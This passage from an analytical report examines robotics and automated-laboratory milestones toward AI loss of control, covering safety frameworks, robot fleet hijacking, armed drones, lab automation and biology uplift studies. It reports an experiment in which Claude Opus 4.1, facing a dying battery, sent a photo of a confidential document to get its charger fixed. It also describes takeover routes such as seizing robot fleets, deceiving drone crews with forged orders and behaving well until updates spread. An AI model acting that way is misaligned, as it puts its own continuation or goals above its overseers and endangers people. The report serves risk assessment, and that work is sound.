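| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; automating AI research; and, as an exploratory category, reasoning that could undermine human control | No threshold |
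| EU code of practice | The same four kinds of weapon; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people | Listed as something that can contribute to a risk |

The EU code comes closest to covering robots. It lists the ability to control physical systems, along with working autonomously and using tools, among the many model capabilities that companies should consider when they look for risks. But being able to operate any robot would not by itself put a model over a threshold set by the code.

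OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its 2025 framework, and that it had strengthened the model's protections. Researchers soon found that the model could also operate a robot arm, an ability for which the framework has no Critical level.

OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk suggest why robots are missing from the risks it tracks. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It also has to be severe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a model that takes half an hour to pick up a block is far from being able to cause harm on that scale.

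There are other plausible reasons. The weapons thresholds mostly concern how much a model helps people who can already do the physical work, so a separate test of robot skills seems unnecessary while people do that work better than robots. Machines also have their own safety laws. And the company that trains a model usually doesn't build the robot, choose where it works or know how many copies of it exist.

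### The case from embodiment gain

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the main argument for taking robots into account. Most of them work at Google DeepMind and the others at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They use "embodiment gain" to mean the capabilities a model gains when connected to sensors and actuators. A false belief or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) might lead to a harmful answer from an ordinary chatbot but a harmful movement from a robot.

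This is part of a broader criticism of how companies manage risk. They test models mainly before release because they assume training largely determines what a model can do. But customers then add tools, more computing time or hardware, and the combination may do things the tests did not reveal. Goemans and colleagues treat embodiment as a problem for the coming years and do not measure it.

When Wu and colleagues first connected GPT-6 Astra to a simulated robot, it succeeded in 43% of attempts on 20 tasks. They then gave it more time to reason and sharper images, let it send several movements at once, and had a trained robot model suggest movements. With these and a few smaller changes, the same model reached 97%. They chose the changes based on results from those 20 tasks, so 97% is probably an overestimate. Even so, a company that had tested only the first setup would have seriously underestimated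 its model. Berman and colleagues also warn of this, since anyone who builds a real robot will give the language model a competent controller.

Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the underlying model still limits what any addition can achieve. The same experiments support this objection. At an intermediate stage, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of attempts, while GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, succeeded in 40% with the same connections and reasoning setting. A company would therefore learn something useful by testing its own model, as long as it also supplied good controllers and tools.

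Goemans and colleagues want model developers to work with hardware manufacturers, and want several companies in the supply chain to share responsibility. That is a better argument for rules on whoever assembles the robot than for a new threshold in the developers' frameworks. The best reason for a threshold is that a model's skill with robots can improve without anyone working on it, as Project Fetch showed, and only the developer can test a new model before its release. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that if its models approached the threshold for automating AI research, it would need to monitor them for abrupt improvement in their skill with robots.

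A cautious first step would be to require a robot test before each major release, with the results published and no automatic consequences. Safeguards could begin when a model reaches a capability tied to a specific harm, such as following a chosen person through a crowd with an ordinary drone. Folding towels would be a poor trigger because it has little to do with how a model could cause a catastrophe.

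### Everyday safety and loss of control

"Robot safety" usually means that a robot doesn't injure people nearby. Loss of control is a different problem, in which a system acts against the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The robot dog that charged at a glass door was unsafe in the usual sense, but it was doing what its users had asked, and a person could switch it off. A robot might also avoid every collision and still prevent its operators from controlling it.

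Existing tests mostly measure everyday safety. International standards for factory robots that work beside people limit how hard a robot may press on or strike each part of the body. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which draws partly on injury reports from hospitals, tests whether a model recognises that an action could hurt someone. SafeAgentBench gives simulated household robots hazardous instructions and records whether they refuse. The instructions cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents, but a robot that refused them all might still resist being switched off.

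Sharrock and colleagues came closer to testing for loss of control. They let their robot's battery run low and made its charger appear broken to the model. They then offered to fix the charger if the model sent them a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture. It may have broken a rule to keep running, or it may not have recognized that the document was confidential. A better experiment would first check that the model recognized this, and also make the same request when the robot's battery was full. If the model refused with a full battery and agreed with a low one, the threat of losing power would be the likely cause.

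Progress in AI can make everyday accidents rarer while making loss of control more dangerous. In the same project, a model drove its robot closer to some stairs to photograph them for a warning to people, and the robot went over the edge. Better spatial judgement would have prevented that fall, but it would also make a robot more useful to a misaligned AI. A company could therefore report fewer accidents every year while its robots became capable of greater deliberate harm.

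## Large fleets of capable robots

The fifth milestone is having enough mobile, dexterous robots in service that an AI could seize or direct them at scale. One robot under hostile control is a danger to the people near it, but the police could probably deal with it. A million robots acting together might be too many for an army. Once capable robots exist, the world can reach this milestone without any further improvement in the robots, as long as factories keep building them and customers keep buying them.

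The number of robots an AI would need depends on what it would use them for. A few dozen might do serious harm in one city. Replacing the soldiers who could refuse to take part in a coup would take thousands at least, and replacing everyone who keeps the electricity on would take far more.

### One software update away

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for worrying about these numbers in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*. They wrote the paper for RAND, an American organisation that researches public policy and security. The robots they fear most would combine AGI with high mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run the AGI. A robot that lacks any one of these is less dangerous, such as an arm bolted to a bench, which cannot leave the room, or a delivery drone, which has no hands to open a cupboard.

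A robot with the whole combination of capabilities could clean offices harmlessly for years and then act very differently if somebody replaced its software. Thousands of identical robots may share the same flaw or receive the same update. Vermeer and colleagues therefore warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They describe a hijacked robot, which would already be inside the building, as an insider threat.

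The damage they expect depends on who controls the robots:

| Who controls the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised groups | Threats against opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
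| Hostile states | Threats against leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

Vermeer and colleagues write that a misaligned AGI, like a hostile state, could coordinate attacks across a whole country. Their main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which would disrupt about a third of American container shipping. Recovery could be slow because people would stop trusting robots after such an attack, and if robots had taken over most repair work by then, there might not be enough trained humans to do it.

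The requirement for AGI on board is probably too strict. The experiments with GPT-6 Astra showed that a large model can already direct a robot from a data centre, and an AI could direct a whole fleet that way. Onboard computing matters mainly because, without it, the authorities could stop the attack by cutting the connection.

A misaligned AI that a company had put in charge of its robot fleet would already have access to the robots, so it would not have to break in like the attacker in the hijacking scenario.

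The total number of robots is also a poor measure of this danger, because a malicious update reaches only the robots that accept it. If 20 companies with separate software each had 50,000 robots in service, an attacker would have to compromise all 20 to control the full million. The humanoid market is much more concentrated. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about 74% of the world's humanoids in the first half of the year. Their share fell to about 55% in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). A more useful figure to track would be the largest number of robots that a single company can update.

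### Specialised robots and bans

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the defences as a pyramid, with safe design at the bottom. For example, a robot that malfunctions should move out of the way and stop. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. Law is at the top, and includes liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans.

Safeguards in existing robots need a lot of improvement. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which safeguards failed on several AI-controlled robots, including a commercial robot dog. Barez recommends protections that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake.

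RAND's most distinctive proposal is to favour specialised robots, based on the computer security principle that a system should have only the functions its job requires. A robot that folds hospital sheets needs two arms and a table, but not legs, a strong grip or a computer that could run AGI. If somebody hijacks it, the hospital loses its laundry service, whereas a hijacked humanoid could leave the room.

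Vermeer and colleagues want to ban the production and sale of armed, generally capable robots with AGI for any civilian use. They also suggest that governments could ban AGI from the software that controls mobile robots, and forbid AGI from writing such software unless a person authorises and supervises the work. Rules would be stricter in especially sensitive places such as the Oval Office, where even a robot vacuum cleaner would be illegal.

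Another suggestion is that robots should accept updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station. This would make it harder to hijack a robot at work, but it would not help if the malicious update came from the manufacturer, because the charging station would still deliver it. A manufacturer could reduce that risk by updating 1% of its robots first and watching them for a week, though an AI that planned ahead might have those robots behave well until the rest had been updated. RAND also wants authorised people to have an encrypted radio link for taking over a robot that misbehaves. The link would be valuable in an emergency, but it would also be an obvious target, because an attacker could use it to take over robots.

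Vermeer and colleagues see few if any restrictions that would cover these risks without an economic cost, since the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it worth buying. They also warn that manufacturers could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and that inspectors might be unable to keep up with millions of machines. They still want governments to start now, while it is fairly cheap to change designs.

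Specialisation may be easier to achieve than the bans because it is often cheaper. Lee has observed that for most tasks a simpler robot can do 90% of the work at lower cost than a humanoid. If that remains true, factories will mostly choose specialised robots, which are safer, even without a law. Homes and small businesses will instead favour general-purpose robots, because they have room for only one robot and want it to do everything.

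### How fast production could grow

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many robots the world makes and how quickly output has been doubling. The last column shows its estimate of the yearly output the world could reach by the end of 2030 if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Possible yearly output by the end of 2030 |
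|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable; 5–10 million plausible |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable; 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | No estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, judging by past surges in other industries |
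| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable; 300–500 million ambitious |

The most numerous machines are the least like those in RAND's worst case, since most wheeled robots and drones have no hands. Humanoids come closest, but manufacturers make about a thousand drones for every humanoid.

Gearboxes are likely to be the first limit on humanoid production. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a precise gearbox that trades speed for force. The humanoid design that Denain and Rivière use as their standard has six planetary and four cycloidal gearboxes. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year, enough of each for about 500,000 humanoids. The true limit is lower because other industries also need these gearboxes.

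If output kept doubling every six months, it would just exceed that limit in the year ending in mid-2028. Five doublings would raise the 2025 total of 16,000 to 512,000.

The limit will rise, because gear factories can expand and don't need to be as clean as chip plants. But at this pace, doubling the supply of gears would allow only six more months of growth. Denain and Rivière treat a fourfold increase in gear output by 2030 as a reasonable minimum, which they think would support between 1.5 and 3 million humanoids a year. The six-month trend would need enough gears for 16 million, so it can continue only if gear production grows much faster than that minimum. Better hands would make the shortage worse, since the standard design has fairly simple ones. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and they think that if enough of the industry adopted similar hands, each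 robot might need three times as many gears or more.

Building a new factory also takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American car plant could switch to making robots in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Nobody could hide construction on that scale, so governments would have months of warning, and probably longer, before output surged. These estimates assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots.

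That warning applies only to new robots. If a software update made existing humanoids useful, there would be no such warning, and the danger would depend on how many robots people had already bought.

#### Output in 2026

Growth has stayed fast but seems to have fallen slightly behind the six-month doubling trend. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same figure for that year as Epoch AI, which makes the firm's later counts easy to compare. Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports more than 16,000 for the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000. In August, Counterpoint predicted more than 50,000 for the whole year, whereas the trend would give 64,000. At exactly 50,000, the doubling time would be a little over seven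 months, and five doublings would take about three years.

Other counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's world total of about 19,100. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives IDC's total of nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. Part of the disagreement may come from differing definitions of a humanoid. While output doubles every six or seven months, a twofold difference in the count changes the date of any threshold by only about half a year.

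Forecasts for later years matter more, and most show growth slowing. IDC now predicts more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, up from the 510,000 it predicted in April. Even the higher figure implies a doubling time of about 11 months from 2025 on.

All these figures count robots made or shipped, but an AI could seize only the ones that still work. Unitree had made about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), and AgiBot had made 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Some of those robots are presumably broken or in storage. If factories made 500,000 robots a year, there would eventually be 1.5 million in service if each lasted three years, but only 125,000 if each lasted three months. The number of robots an attacker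 could find therefore also depends on durability, which Lee stresses as a condition for replacing people.

### What people buy humanoids for

Rising sales of humanoids do not yet suggest that the robots work, because most buyers do not want them for labour. Wang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot production surges* that, by Interact Analysis's count, only about 10% of the more than 20,000 humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use. Most of the rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. Even the real-world projects were mainly small trials that depended on government subsidies, investors or business partners. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives a similar estimate for the same year, with performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounting for more than 85% of about 18,000 humanoids.

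The share of humanoids doing industrial work has grown since then. In the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, 13% of humanoids went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. More than 60% still went to entertainment, research and data collection. In the third quarter, Infox.ru reports, most of the growth came from services such as shops and theme parks, while industrial use was still mainly trials. AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in the parks of the Chinese company Chimelong by the end of the year.

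Smart Analytics Global disagrees, and puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The two firms may classify uses differently. Commercial uses can include renting out robots to dance at weddings, which is not evidence that machines can replace electricians.

Cheap consumer robots could distort the numbers even more. Zhang (2026) reports in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* that a Chinese company raised its total output from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in two weeks. The robots start at about $3,000, and deliveries began only in October. According to Daily Maverick, Counterpoint said that products like one humanoid priced below $1,600 are designed for interaction and mobility rather than for completing tasks. A popular toy could make the world's humanoid fleet ten times larger while adding almost nothing to what an AI could do with it.

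Still, research purchases are some evidence about the future, because many of these humanoids are used to produce the training data that robots lack. A laboratory that buys 500 robots to record people steering them gets no useful work from them, but the recordings may help robots become capable of useful work sooner. Wang expects a commercial turning point only after 2032. If Wang is right, sales could rise for several years before most of the robots were worth hijacking.

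One way to correct the count is to apply the teleoperation test. If a model of robot passes it for climbing stairs, opening doors and using ordinary tools, the count should include every robot of that model, even those used only for dancing.

### The canary in the coal mine

Lee calls humanoid robots "a canary in the coal mine", meaning an early warning. In Cotra and Lee's debate, he predicts that most automation will instead use specialised machines, each paired with a person who does the last 1 to 5% of the job, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor, unloading a driverless truck or repairing whatever has broken. He expects businesses to then expand and still need people.

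A humanoid makes economic sense mainly where a business wants to replace that person too. Lee would therefore take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. If humanoids could fill a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. He also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even if they were "not amazing", would suggest that he was wrong and that AI could do without people relatively soon.

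Cotra accepts that humanoids are special, but she would count automation of any kind. Suppose a mine employs 1,000 people and replaces 900 of them with driverless trucks and fixed machinery, without using any humanoids. The AI systems that depend on that mine now need 900 fewer people. She wants researchers to map everything that goes into producing and running AI and record which steps people still do. If specialised machines also failed to take over more of those steps, she would conclude that progress was slower than she expected.

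Both are right about different parts of the process. Cotra's measure would detect the automation of the 900 jobs, and Lee's would detect that of the last 100, which are probably the hardest to automate. An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would need to replace all 1,000 workers, but one that only wanted to rule might leave the last 100 jobs to miners who obeyed it. Cotra's measure would give an earlier warning of this second danger.

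Humanoid shipments are on course to triple in 2026, so judged by shipments alone, the takeoff Lee described may have begun. But his argument depends on customers buying humanoids to replace workers, and so far theme parks and laboratories are buying most of them. A better warning sign would be the number of humanoids still doing the same job a year after any subsidy ended, because customers don't keep paying for a factory robot just for its novelty.

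Cotra also asked Lee whether to extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee said manufacturing costs become quite predictable once such a trend starts, but repairs are a separate problem. This is another reason to count robots that keep working instead of robots sold.

Neither measure is much use as a warning of the kind of attack RAND describes. Hijacked cars and drones could do great damage without replacing any workers, and they already far outnumber humanoid robots.

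### Armed drones

Vermeer and colleagues deliberately leave out robots that a country builds for its own wars. That is reasonable in an analysis of hijacked civilian machines, but it excludes robots designed to kill. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produce more than 2 million first-person view (FPV) drones a year, largely because of the war in Ukraine. Pilots steer these drones by watching live video from the drone's camera. Many of the 16 million drones made in 2025 carry no weapon.

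Armed drones already meet a version of this milestone on numbers alone, and they don't need hands to attack from the air. They would also give less warning than humanoids. Drone production in Ukraine grew from small workshops, so someone watching for giant construction sites would have missed it.

The comparison leaves out the people needed to charge an ordinary FPV drone, arm it, carry it within range and fly it. Many of these drones are destroyed on their first mission, so producing 2 million a year doesn't mean having 2 million in stock. An AI that took over the video links would still depend on ground crews, who could stop launching drones once they noticed something was wrong. The AI might keep them launching for a while with forged orders.

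Software is taking over some of this work, but armies publish little about how much. *Project Pilot* showed that AI models are starting to fly drones, though not yet reliably. Drones that could choose their own targets would not need a pilot, and automatic launchers would replace most of the crew.

Drones could partly substitute for soldiers if an AI were trying to gain power. They could make resistance deadly, but they cannot search a building, guard prisoners or run a ministry. They would be almost useless to an AI trying to survive without humans, because they cannot repair anything, including each other.

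The number of armed drones one person can launch and direct matters more as a warning than the number that exist. An attack with 1,000 drones at once takes 1,000 people if each drone needs its own pilot, and any of them could refuse or warn somebody. If one operator can launch and direct all 1,000, an AI would need to deceive only that person, or nobody if the AI is the operator.

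## Automated laboratories and microscopic machines

The sixth milestone is an AI that designs, makes and tests physical things using laboratory equipment, with few or no people involved. Laboratory robots' tasks are easier than household robots' because samples sit in identical containers at positions stored in the software. An AI that used this equipment well might not need large robots. It could make something hazardous directly or, more speculatively, make tiny machines that build whatever else it needs.

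The AI might not need to own the equipment either. Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions over the internet, machines run the experiment, and the results come back as data. Coefficient Giving's open research questions include the danger from these laboratories and how to control it.

### From ordered molecules to tiny machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. In his scenario, a superintelligent AI with internet access designs some molecules, orders them from companies that make them to order, and persuades someone who doesn't know their purpose to combine them. The molecules form crude microscopic tools, which build better tools until the AI no longer depends on human industry. This works only if physics allows such machines, the AI can design them with very little trial and error, and nobody at the supplier or in the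 laboratory stops it.

Yudkowsky offers the story as a lower bound, because he expects an AI much smarter than he is to find a better plan. Showing that this plan would fail therefore doesn't refute him, which leaves critics with little to test.

Ajeya Cotra describes a slower version in her debate with Lee. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots through laboratory research until they produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This would be a second route to AI that can survive without humans, and she finds it hard to argue that its probability is very low. Her version allows for plenty of experiments, so the AI doesn't have to get everything right by thought alone.

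Timothy B. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a solution, but thinks it could take decades and a different kind of technology. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, yet nobody is close to making a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He and Cotra disagree mainly about how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best humans could discover radically new technology.

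### What automated laboratories have done

Both versions begin in a laboratory, and AI systems now run experiments in several laboratories. The best documented case is a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes their attempt to make a protein more cheaply with a method that uses the contents of cells instead of living cells.

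GPT-5 designed the experiments on plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures, each repeated four times, along with wells for comparison. A program rejected any design the machines could not carry out. Robots then combined the ingredients, usually left them to react for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes on what they might mean, and designed the next round.

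In six rounds over six months, GPT-5 tried 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Only two plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly and left out nearly all the ingredients. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had set the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

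It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave it internet access, more data and the paper describing the previous record. They had also just improved two of the main ingredients themselves. They did not compare GPT-5 with human scientists or an ordinary optimisation program designing experiments for the same robots. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that the team did by hand in small tubes, because the mixtures yield more protein there than on plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the result covers one protein and one version of the method.

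In automated laboratories, experts usually choose the instruments, fix the procedure and set the goal, and AI helps with only some of the steps (江, 2026, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, which they presented in *Nature* in November 2026, to avoid these limits. Each instrument has a plain-language description of what it can do and how to call it, so several AI agents can plan an experiment, write the code, run the machines and revise the plan.

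In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and read it back exactly. The run took 11,382 hardware operations. If each operation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that ruined the run, the run would succeed about a third of the time. The machines must therefore have been very reliable, or the system must have coped with many of their faults.

Google's system is more modest. According to 张 (2026, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*), the system's software keeps a running model of the bench, including the position of the robot arm and the liquid left in each well. It checks every instruction against this model to keep the robot from hitting something or drawing from an empty well. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports that the approach has found molecules that bind strongly to cancer targets.

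The A-Lab in Berkeley makes new materials from powders about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work stops, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to solve the problem through the laboratory's cameras (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). The laboratory's researchers also had to correct a 2023 *Nature* paper reporting dozens of new materials, after outsiders questioned whether the materials were really new.

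People still had work to do in all four laboratories:

| Laboratory | What people still did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Wrote the programs that ran the instruments; prepared, loaded and unloaded materials; corrected ingredients that dispensed badly |
| AutoDNA | Built and set up the laboratory; prepared and restocked materials; fixed a few equipment failures; interpreted some results |
| Google | Reviewed the designs; checked the plans; supervised the robots |
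| A-Lab | Chose what to investigate; improved the machines; dealt with faults the robots couldn't clear |

The AutoDNA entry comes from Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026). Turner also notes that AutoDNA's experiments involved no cells or animals.

Machines now do much of the repetitive handling of liquids and powders, while people restock supplies and deal with surprises. A robot arm that could use ordinary bench equipment might do some of the work people still do. *LabVLA* (2026) introduces a model for controlling such robots, but it was tested mostly in simulation, and the tests on a real robot covered only four tasks. In a real laboratory, a robot would also have to cope with contamination, ingredients that vary between batches and instruments that drift out of calibration.

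AI systems also have trouble choosing what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked for the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what each laboratory actually decided. They read earlier results well, and often showed that they had the relevant knowledge when given a one-sentence hint. The score probably understates their ability somewhat, because a different choice from the laboratory's might have been just as good.

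### Physics, time and screening

*Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, popularized the idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley later argued that such machines could not work because their fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to place single atoms precisely, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers and that living cells already use molecular machines to build proteins. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals.

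Bacteria are microscopic machines that copy themselves from simple ingredients, so physics clearly allows self-replication at that scale. But an AI that relied on tiny machines to keep running would need them to do work that bacteria don't do, such as repairing power stations and making computer chips, or it would need to run on something other than chips. The existence of bacteria doesn't show that either option is practical, though nobody has shown that either is impossible.

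Even if a design is possible, finding it may take many experiments. R&D World's *The self-driving lab* says a single synthetic biology project can require hundreds of rounds of designing, building and testing. The last three rounds of the OpenAI and Ginkgo project took two months, or about three weeks each. At that speed, 200 rounds would take more than 11 years. The reaction usually took only 20 hours, so much of each round was presumably spent on preparation, waiting for machines and working through dozens of plates. If better automation cut a round to one day, 200 rounds would take less than seven months.

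A superintelligent AI couldn't make the reaction finish sooner, but it might need fewer rounds of experiments by learning more from each. OpenAI reported in *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) that GPT-5 had already suggested changes that made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. Running many laboratories in parallel would help too, except where one experiment depends on the result of another.

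Yudkowsky's plan requires the AI to skip nearly all of this. The best evidence that theory can sometimes replace experiments is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that in 2020 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and there is no similar collection of data for machines that nobody has built.

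At one point in Google's experiments, the system concluded that it had found a better molecule, but a comparison test showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target at all. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. An AI that worked only from theory would have kept the wrong molecule. A much more capable AI would make fewer such mistakes, but a single mistake can still ruin a plan with many untested steps.

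DNA suppliers are another obstacle, because many of them compare orders with lists of known dangers and check who the customer is. The lists offer less protection against something entirely new, which is what Yudkowsky has in mind, but checking the customer could still expose a false identity. Laboratories that make DNA themselves, as AutoDNA has done, would need similar checks in their software. Turner warns that a laboratory can be safe to operate and still lack protection against misuse.

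### Whether AI helps beginners at the bench

An AI without an automated laboratory would need people to do its experiments, and they might lack the skill. Controlled studies of beginners offer some evidence on how much this matters. The largest, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models with safety filters turned off, while the other 76 people could use only the internet.

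Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five biology tasks, with no instructions beyond the goal. The judges didn't know who had used AI. Only four people with AI (5.2% of that group) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks.

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was slightly harmful, to 2.62. The group with AI also tended to get further through the steps of a task, even when they didn't finish it.

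It is unclear whether poor manual skill held people back. The organisers expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. On a task that needed more planning, the models often gave wrong answers, so some failures came from bad advice. However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn some bench skills better by watching than by reading.

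AI helped beginners much more in a study done entirely on computers, where those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may therefore help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two studies measured different things, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is only a rough guide. The earlier bench trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) are too small to settle the question, since one had eight participants and the other had ten.

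Newer models may give better advice, and automation could reduce the manual skill a beginner needs. Hong and colleagues caution against applying their estimate to AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. Someone who requests an experiment from an automated laboratory doesn't need the skill to perform it, because the laboratory's builders have already supplied much of that skill. Turner points out that the AutoDNA paper doesn't show that beginners could do dangerous work this way or measure how much help they would get.

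### Choosing a threshold

The length of time a laboratory can run before it needs a person is a better measure of automation than the share of steps done without people, as long as observers also count the preparation that people did beforehand. The share of steps can be misleading. If people had stepped in ten times during AutoDNA's run of 11,382 operations, the run would still have been more than 99.9% automatic, but without those people it would have stopped at the first problem.

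The range of experiments a laboratory can do matters as well as how rarely it needs help. A laboratory that tests thousands of versions of one mixture may be unable to do any other experiment. The LabVLA paper proposes four levels of competence, from apprentice to scientist, instead of a single average score. An average could hide that a system follows fixed procedures well but can't respond when one fails.

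A laboratory's ability to repair its equipment is probably the most informative of the three measures. The laboratory must detect an unexpected fault, find the cause and handle parts that nobody laid out for a robot. A laboratory that could do this would have solved some of the problems that still keep robots out of ordinary workshops.

A practical test could combine all three. Outsiders might choose 20 harmless experiments from several fields, stock the laboratory with unprepared materials and lock it for 30 days. They would introduce faults, such as a jammed rack, a leaking tube and a result that looks like a success but isn't. The laboratory would clearly pass if it finished 15 of the experiments correctly without outside help. No reported result from the four laboratories above comes close to this.

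A misaligned AI might be able to cause harm without meeting such a standard, because technicians who load numbered bottles without knowing what the experiment is for have little reason to refuse. Regulators should therefore also track how many people understand an experiment and can stop it before it runs. That number could fall to zero years before machines can repair a leaking tube. Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioning whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight.

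Microscopic machines that copy themselves would be a much less useful warning sign. Planned Obsolescence places bacteria-like machines that replicate within hours near the end of a long period of AI growth, after AI systems have gone far beyond human science. If that order is right, people would have lost control of AI or found a way to keep it long before such machines appeared.

Even if the machines came earlier, as Cotra thinks possible, there would be little time to respond. If one had the mass of a bacterium and its population doubled every three hours, its descendants would weigh a tonne in about a week, given unlimited materials and energy. Real machines would run short of materials or energy and grow more slowly, but they wouldn't need the new factories that make growth in humanoid production easy to see.

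Any useful warning would have to come from the research beforehand. In Cotra's version, that research could involve years of experiments, orders for unusual materials, and machines that copied some but not all of their parts. Cloud laboratories and suppliers could look for that pattern in their records. If Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligent AI would need very few experiments, the only signs might be a small order and a person who had agreed to mix the contents.

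## An AI population that needs no humans

The seventh milestone is an industrial system that would keep running and growing if every person died. Ajeya Cotra calls this self-sufficient AI. Her definition includes the AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The system is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep copying themselves without people until they reached hard physical limits.

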